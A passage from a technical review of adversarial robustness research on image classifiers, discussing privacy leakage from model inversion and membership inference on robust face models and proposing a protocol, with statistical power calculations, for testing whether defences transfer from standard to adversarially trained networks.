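| FaceScrub, trained at 0.031 | 89.1 | 43.0 | 90.1 |
| CelebA, standard | 84.5 | 45.9 | 51.8 |
| CelebA, trained at 0.0025 | 81.8 | 41.5 | 71.3 |
| CelebA, trained at 0.01 | 74.8 | 26.6 | 73.4 |

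Adversarial training made all four networks look more private under the standard evaluator but much leakier under the robust one.

Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth. The standard evaluator may miss visible facial structure and respond to patterns that people can't see, which would make its scores too low for faces recovered from robust models. But the robust evaluator may give those faces higher scores because it learned similar features. In the transfer experiments, robust classifiers shared gradients more with one another than with standard ones, so this is a real possibility.

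A third measure is inconclusive. Smith and colleagues also used FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network, to measure how far the reconstructed faces lay from real photographs of the target. Smaller distances mean more leakage. Under the strongest of three attacks on FaceScrub, the distance was 0.712 for the standard network, 0.758 for the network trained at 0.01 and 0.829 for the one trained at 0.031, so the standard network leaked most. On CelebA, the network with the smaller training budget leaked slightly more than the standard one, at 0.822 against 0.838. Having people compare the reconstructions with photographs would be a better test than using any of these networks.

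Lower clean accuracy may explain some of the apparent privacy of robust models. In Torp and colleagues' experiments, stopping a standard network's training early cut its clean accuracy from 95.8% to 91.7% and its leakage from 88.1% to 63.4%. The robust FaceScrub network, with 92.8% clean accuracy, had 67.6% leakage when measured with the same kind of evaluator, which is about what its accuracy alone would suggest.

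These networks are also less robust than the name implies. With perturbations of 8/255, AutoAttack left the FaceScrub networks with 0.2% and 12.8% robust accuracy. With smaller perturbations of 0.0025, they kept 89.1% and 84.8%, while the standard network kept 5.4%. The results are therefore informative about moderately robust face classifiers, but not necessarily about models like those at the top of RobustBench.

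### How well robustness predicts leakage

Smith and colleagues think that leakage rises with robustness, and that weak attacks and the standard evaluator had hidden this. They fitted a new regression to 16 networks and tested it on 32 others, including the robust ones. With PPA and the standard evaluator, the regression scored 0.598 on a measure of fit for those 32 networks, where 1 is perfect. With stronger attacks and the robust evaluator, it scored 0.740, with a typical error of about 16 percentage points.

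The prediction for robust models is an extrapolation, however. No network used to fit the regression had more than 28.4% robust accuracy at 0.0025, while the robust ones had between 62.9% and 89.1%. For the FaceScrub ResNet-152 trained at 0.031, the regression predicts leakage of about 96%, whether it is fitted with the standard evaluator or the robust one. The measured leakage was 43.0% with the standard evaluator and 90.1% with the robust one. Whether robust models fit the theory therefore depends heavily on which evaluator is accurate.

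### Membership inference on robust models

In *RobustBench*, Croce and colleagues also measured privacy leakage by running membership inference attacks on robust CIFAR-10 models, using the models' confidence on adversarially perturbed training and test pictures. Some robust models leaked less than a standard one, and leakage did not correlate strongly with robust accuracy. These results look at first like evidence against Torp and colleagues' theory.

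The generalisation gap largely determined how well the attack worked. Using the model's confidence added little to the simple attack that checks only whether the predicted label is correct. Training methods that reduce the gap, such as early stopping, should therefore reduce this leakage. Early stopping can also raise robust accuracy, so it may improve both privacy and robustness.

But this attack measures a different kind of leakage. Torp and colleagues' experiment with shuffled labels shows how far the two can diverge. Their ordinary ResNet-152 had 100% accuracy on training pictures and 95.8% on new ones, so the simple membership attack would be right only 52.1% of the time. Inversion nevertheless recovered recognisable faces for 88.2% of attempts. The network with shuffled labels had 99.6% training accuracy and 0.1% test accuracy. An attacker who knew the assigned labels could identify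 members about 99.8% of the time, although inversion failed completely. (The membership figures follow from the formula above and don't come from an actual attack.)

To recognise a class, a network must learn what it looks like, but it can do this without memorising any single picture. Membership inference exploits the difference between how the network responds to pictures it was trained on and to other pictures, while inversion exploits what it has learned about the class. RobustBench's results therefore neither refute nor support the claim about non-robust features.

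The data determines which attack matters. If each class is a person, inversion can expose that person's face. In the hospital that sorts X-rays, reconstructing a typical pneumonia X-ray may reveal nothing about any patient, but learning that a particular patient's X-ray was in the training set could reveal a diagnosis.

Earlier research on membership inference found more reason for concern. Torp and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Song and colleagues in which robust models were often vulnerable, and a 2020 study by Hayes on how the perturbation budget and training set size affect that vulnerability. In 2021, Croce and colleagues concluded that the vulnerability isn't inevitable. Their attack was simple, though, and a stronger one might reveal leakage that the generalisation gap doesn't explain.

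### Privacy defences under stronger attacks

Inversion defences also lose much of their apparent benefit on standard networks when the attack improves. Smith and colleagues replaced PPA's loss with one that keeps a useful gradient even when the classifier is confident, and multiplied the learning rate by ten. They also tried ordinary cross-entropy loss at the higher learning rate. The table gives leakage, in per cent, for the ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, according to the standard evaluator.

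| Defence | Default PPA | Strongest of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 96.9 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 |
| NegLS | 10.5 | 69.2 |
| MID | 39.1 | 59.0 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1 | 45.9 |
| AT-AT | 5.8 | 5.8 |

A defence's privacy gain is how much it reduces leakage on the same base model. The gain shrank from 42.2 points to 9.6 for Trap-MID, which plants a false pattern for the attack to find, and from 71.8 to 27.7 for NegLS. The NegLS paper tested a higher learning rate and a cross-entropy loss separately but never together, so it missed this weakness. TL-DMI kept a gain of 51.0 points.

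AT-AT didn't leak more under these attacks, so its privacy is less likely to be the result of a failed search. But AT-AT leaves the network extremely easy to fool. At a budget of 0.00001, far too small to change a pixel value by one level, AutoAttack cut the network's accuracy on FaceScrub to 11.9%.

### What would confirm or refute the conflict

Smith and colleagues attacked robust models without privacy defences, and models with privacy defences but no adversarial training. They didn't attack any model with both, so their experiments can't show whether a privacy defence works on a robust model.

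The theory predicts that combining TL-DMI with adversarial training would weaken either the privacy protection or the robustness. If TL-DMI protects faces by shifting the network towards non-robust features, adversarial training should shift it back towards robust ones.

TL-DMI is convenient to test on a robust model because it starts from a network trained on public pictures and retrains only the later layers. Researchers could start from a robust ImageNet model and adversarially train the later layers on faces. BiDO and MID add penalties to the training loss, so they could be combined with adversarial training too.

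The FaceScrub network trained at 0.031 could serve as the base model. It has 84.8% robust accuracy at 0.0025, and its leakage under the strongest attack is 96.0%, as measured by the robust evaluator. If a defence reduced leakage to 50% while robust accuracy stayed near 85% and clean accuracy near 89%, privacy wouldn't have required non-robust features, and the conflict would be refuted for that defence. If leakage fell to 50% but robust accuracy dropped towards the standard network's 5.4%, the result would support the theory. If the defence hardly reduced leakage, it would have failed on a robust model after succeeding on a standard one, as the theory predicts, although poor settings for the combined training could produce the same outcome.

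The attack would have to be adapted to each combination, since a weak attack could hide the conflict. The result would also need to hold for both evaluators, and preferably for human judges. Otherwise, a change in the kind of features in the reconstructions could be mistaken for a change in privacy.

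## A test protocol that could establish transfer

Chen and colleagues' test of RMC is the closest thing to a direct comparison so far. The defence helped standard networks but harmed adversarially trained ones. Results from one defence can't show whether gains on standard networks predict gains on robust models in general. Testing that would require running several defences on the same set of standard and robust models.

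The attacks and most of the checks in the protocol below come from published guidance. The choice of base models and the criteria for transfer are new proposals.

| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| Train matched base models at several budgets and add public robust models | New proposal |
| Choose every defence's settings by one rule | New proposal |
| Attack each combination with full knowledge of the defence | Carlini and colleagues |
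| Add transfer attacks from the undefended base model | Croce and colleagues |
| Plant adversarial examples to check the attack | *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* |
| Report clean accuracy | Carlini and colleagues |
| Compare gains by three criteria, using the same pictures throughout | New proposal |

### Base models that differ only in their training

Researchers would train one architecture, such as WideResNet-28-10, on the same images and schedule, changing only the training perturbation budget. Suitable values are 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A budget of zero gives ordinary training, so the standard network comes from the same program as the robust ones. Researchers would test every network at a budget of 8/255.

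The networks trained at 2/255 and 4/255 help avoid the floor effect, because they should still get some pictures right when attacked at 8/255. The series would also show how the gain changes as the base model becomes more robust. If the gain shrinks steadily towards zero, the defence may have fewer errors left to correct. If it turns negative, the defence is probably undoing some of the protection that adversarial training provided.

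Results vary between training runs, so each budget needs at least three networks with different random starting points. If adversarial training takes seven times as long as ordinary training, these 12 networks take as much computation as 66 ordinary ones.

The experiment also needs robust models that other people trained, in case the laboratory's own are poor. The RobustBench software page, maintained by Croce and colleagues, lists a standard WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and 15 robust ones, with robust accuracies from 54.92% to 67.73%. It would be reasonable to use three of the robust ones from different research groups, including the most robust. Testing them can show whether a result from the matched series holds for models trained elsewhere, but not that adversarial training caused a difference in gain, because their training data and methods differ.

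### One rule for the settings

Many defences have a strength setting, such as the number of noise steps in a purifier. Lee and Kim's results show that the best setting can depend on the base model. A researcher who tuned the purifier on the standard network and copied the setting to a robust model couldn't tell whether a bad result came from the defence or the setting.

The same tuning rule should therefore apply to every base model. For example, researchers could set aside some images for tuning, try the same list of settings on each base model, and exclude any setting that lowers clean accuracy by more than two points. They would then choose the remaining setting with the highest accuracy under an adaptive attack. The two-point limit is arbitrary, but they should fix it before they see any results. The list shouldn't include "off", because researchers who can switch the defence off during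 tuning will rarely find that it does harm.

Testing the standard network's chosen setting on the robust models without retuning is also worthwhile, because it shows what would happen to someone who installed the defence exactly as published.

### Attacking every combination

Evaluators have to adapt the attack to the defence and also retune it for each base model. An attack tuned only on the standard network may miss adversarial examples on a robust one, and the resulting false gain in robustness would look like successful transfer.

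Several checks from Carlini and colleagues can expose a faulty attack:

- Doubling the number of attack steps shouldn't increase the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation should succeed on every picture.
- Random noise, with at least 10,000 tries per picture, should succeed less often than the attack.
- If a defence uses random numbers, the attack should succeed when those numbers are fixed.

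Every combination also needs transfer attacks, starting with the undefended base model, as Croce and colleagues recommend. Standard surrogates had little success against robust targets in the studies described earlier, but the RobustBench paper by Croce and colleagues reports strong transfer from standard to robust networks and poor transfer in the opposite direction. Relying on one kind of surrogate would be risky because the evidence is so inconsistent.

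Evaluators should then combine the attacks picture by picture. Suppose one attack fools a system on pictures 1 to 300 out of 1,000, and another fools it on pictures 201 to 500. Robust accuracy is 70% against each attack alone, but 50% against an attacker who can try both. Evaluators should report the 50% figure.

### Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

An attack can pass all these checks and still be too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes a more direct test, which modifies the defended model so that every test picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget. A good attack should find one for nearly every picture.

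For each picture, the test draws some random points well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit. It then replaces only the network's last layer with one trained to output 0 for the inner points and 1 for those at the limit. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every sampled point at the limit is an adversarial example, because its label differs from the original picture's. If it can't separate them, the test skips that picture.

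The evaluator runs the original attack on the modified model and counts how often it finds a point labelled 1. The attack must succeed on at least 95% of pictures to pass. The evaluator also tries a random search with about the same number of queries, because passing means little if guessing works too. The paper recommends starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If random search then does nearly as well, the attack is probably poor.

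The test flagged 11 of 13 published evaluations, all of which had overestimated robustness. In one case, the original attack found only 4% of the planted examples because a bug let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. With the bug fixed and the steps increased from 20 to 75, the attack found all of them. It also cut the defence's robust accuracy from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

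Detectors also need a reversed version of the test, in which the attack has to find a planted example that the detector flags. This exposes attacks that ignore the detector. The original attack on one detector scored 26% on the ordinary version and 63% on the reversed one. An adapted attack scored 99% and lowered the detector's robust accuracy from the claimed 99% to below 12%.

One of the two evaluations that wrongly passed used an otherwise sound attack with the wrong labels. It pushed images away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. On the other defence, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. A pass therefore doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences still scored below 95%, so an attack that fails the test can still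 be useful.

The protocol would repeat the test for every combination of defence and base model, because each network represents pictures differently. Robust networks respond less to small changes, so the new layer may more often fail to separate the points, and researchers should report how many pictures they skipped. With a randomised purifier, a planted example may fool the model on one run and not on the next. Fixing the random numbers during the test would solve this, but the test would then no longer check how well the attack works under randomness.

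### Choosing an attack with AttackBench

Attacks with the same name can differ greatly in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that has compared 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including both standard and robust models. Every attack gets the same number of queries, with each forward or backward pass through the network counted as one, and AttackBench keeps the best perturbation found at any point in the run.

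For each attack, AttackBench plots the model's accuracy against the perturbation budget. A strong attack makes accuracy fall quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. AttackBench also draws the curve for the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each picture. As Scionis and colleagues write it, with simpler symbols here, an attack's optimality is

(M − A) / (M − B)

Optimality is (M − A)/(M − B), where A is the area under the attack's curve, B is the area under the best combined curve, and M is the area if accuracy stayed at its clean level up to the budget where the best combined curve reaches zero. For example, if M = 18, A = 9 and B = 8, optimality is 9/10, or 90%.

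On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack had an optimality of 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the loss function and the number of restarts. A researcher who used the weaker version could report a large gain in robustness that came entirely from the software.

Optimality compares an attack only with the others in the benchmark. If a defence makes all of them perform poorly, the best one still looks close to optimal. AttackBench is therefore most useful for choosing attacks on the undefended base models, while planted examples are a better check on the defended ones.

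### What RobustBench leaves out

RobustBench tests robust models independently, but it bans zero gradients, random components and optimisation at prediction time, which excludes many of the add-on defences discussed here. Croce and colleagues argued that such defences need individually tailored attacks, which are slow to develop and hard to standardise. A model that gives random answers to the same picture also needs a different definition of robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues promised to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests became available, and named test-time defences as a possible extension.

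In May 2026, the software page by Croce and colleagues still listed the same three restrictions, with an exception for defences with provable guarantees. The latest news item on the page is from May 2022, so the maintainers may not have reconsidered the rules recently. The list of models includes SODEF, which solves a differential equation for each picture, so the restrictions aren't entirely strict.

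The restrictions make the leaderboard more reliable, but randomised purifiers and most test-time defences then get an independent evaluation only if another research group attacks them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-evaluated earlier ones. In their later study of test-time defences, Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the restrictions may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models.

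AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even when a model meets the rules. On one such model, it measured 18.50% robust accuracy, but running its gradient-free Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced the figure to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning when the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2% after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

### Three meanings of transfer

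The basic comparison is the difference between a defence's gain on a robust model and its gain on the matched standard network:

T = G(robust) − G(standard)

T alone can't show whether a defence transfers. It will usually be negative, because a robust model has less headroom, and a value near zero may only mean that the defence did little on either model. "Transfer" could mean any of the following:

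- **Same sign:** the defence improves both models.
- **Similar share of headroom:** the defence recovers about the same fraction of what each model loses under attack.
- **Same ranking:** the defences that help the standard network most also help the robust model most.

In the invented example below, the standard network has 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so its headroom is 95 points. The robust model has 90% clean accuracy and 65% robust accuracy, which leaves 25 points. The three defences don't change clean accuracy.

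| Defence | Gain on standard network | Share of headroom | Gain on robust model | Share of headroom | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +38 | 40% | +2 | 8% | −36 |
| B | +19 | 20% | +5 | 20% | −14 |
| C | +9.5 | 10% | −1 | −4% | −10.5 |

A helps both models, so it transfers by sign. It doesn't transfer by share, because its share of the headroom falls from 40% to 8%. B transfers by both sign and share. C fails both tests, although its T is the closest to zero. The ranking only partly transfers, because C comes last on both models but A and B swap places.

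Each criterion suits a different decision. Someone who already has a robust model mainly needs to know the sign. The share of headroom helps predict how large the improvement will be. The ranking matters to researchers screening many ideas on a standard network. In this example, a researcher who kept only the best defence from the standard network would choose A and miss B, which is better for the robust model.

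The sign criterion depends almost entirely on the robust model, because of the floor effect. For the share criterion, researchers must decide in advance what counts as similar, such as a difference of no more than ten percentage points. A ranking needs enough defences to be convincing, because two unrelated rankings agree completely one time in six with three defences and one time in 120 with five.

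### How many pictures and models

Gains on robust models are often only a percentage point or two, so the test needs enough pictures to distinguish such gains from chance. Using the same pictures with and without the defence makes this much easier, because most pictures give the same result both times and only those that change contribute to the gain.

Score a picture +1 if the defence turns an error under attack into a correct answer, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes. The average score is the gain, g. If d is the share of pictures that change and n is the number of pictures, the 95% interval is approximately

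g ± 1.96 · √((d − g²) / n)

Suppose the defence changes 5% of the results and the gain is small enough to ignore g². For an interval of ±1 percentage point, the number of pictures is

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 1,900

If the defence changed the results for 95 of 1,900 pictures, rescuing 65 and losing 30, the gain would be 35/1,900, or 1.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.8. If researchers instead tested the defended and undefended models on different pictures, they would need about 17,500 for each to get the same precision, assuming both models had about 65% robust accuracy.

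If a defence changes 5% of the results, the usual 1,000 images give an interval of about ±1.4 points. A defence that changes 15% of the results needs about 5,800 images for an interval of ±1 point. For a randomised defence, each image's score should be the share of runs that classify it correctly, instead of the result of a single run.

T is less precise than the gain on the robust model because the defence changes far more results on the standard network. For defence A, the 38-point gain on the standard network means at least 38% of its results change. If the changes on the two models are unrelated, the interval for T with 1,900 pictures is about ±2.4 points.

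These intervals apply only to the particular networks tested. Suppose a defence gains 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3 points on three networks that differ only in their random starting points. The average gain is 0.4 points, but the 95% interval for the average across all networks trained the same way is about ±1.9 points. Testing on more pictures wouldn't narrow this interval much if the networks really differ by this amount. With ten networks and the same spread, it would shrink to about ±0.5 points.

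No interval accounts for a weak attack. A measured gain of 1.8 ± 1.0 points can still disappear when someone finds a better one.

### What to report besides the gain

Every result should include the same system's accuracy on clean pictures. For defences that reject pictures, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how this accuracy falls as the rejection threshold changes.

They also recommend plotting robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, which would show whether the ranking of defences changes with the budget. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest successful perturbation for each image, so one run produces the whole curve.

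Evaluators should measure running time against the undefended base model on the same hardware, as Croce and colleagues did in their study of test-time defences. The results table should also include the undefended robust models.

Testers should compare a slow defence with another method that also uses extra computation, such as Pérez and colleagues' averaging over each picture and its mirror image. If a defence takes 40 times as long as its base model and gains less than this averaging does, few people would have reason to use it.

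### A version for small laboratories

The full experiment attacks 12 matched networks and three public models, each undefended and with each of five defences, which makes 90 systems. At 1,900 pictures per system, that is 171,000 attacks, each of which may need thousands of queries.

A small laboratory could test one defence on four downloaded WideResNet-28-10 models, one standard and three robust ones from different groups. Testing each model with and without the defence gives eight systems. With 1,000 images per system, the total is 8,000, about a twentieth of the full version, and the laboratory doesn't have to train a base model.

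The laboratory can save computation on the undefended models too. Scionis and colleagues offer packages of attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture. On 13 models that they hadn't used to design the packages, the smallest package had an optimality of at least 98.5% under ℓ∞ and matched or beat AutoAttack on nine. The defended systems still need an adaptive attack and the planted-example test.

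The laboratory can save more work by testing a robust model first. It should compute strong perturbations on the model without the defence, then apply them to the defended version. This simple attack removed most of dent's apparent gain. If the defended model already does no better than the undefended one, the laboratory can stop before designing an adaptive attack, because a stronger attack could only lower the defended score. This reasoning requires an accurate score for the undefended model, which is usually available for plain adversarially trained models.

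If the defence survives the adaptive attacks and its gain is clearly above zero on all three robust models, the laboratory can claim that the sign transfers to those models under the attacks it tried. With an interval of about ±1.4 points, it can't confirm a gain of one point or rule out a loss of the same size. It also can't attribute any difference between the standard and robust models to adversarial training, because the downloaded models also differ in their training data and methods. Testing a single defence gives no evidence about rankings, so it can't justify screening other defences on standard networks.
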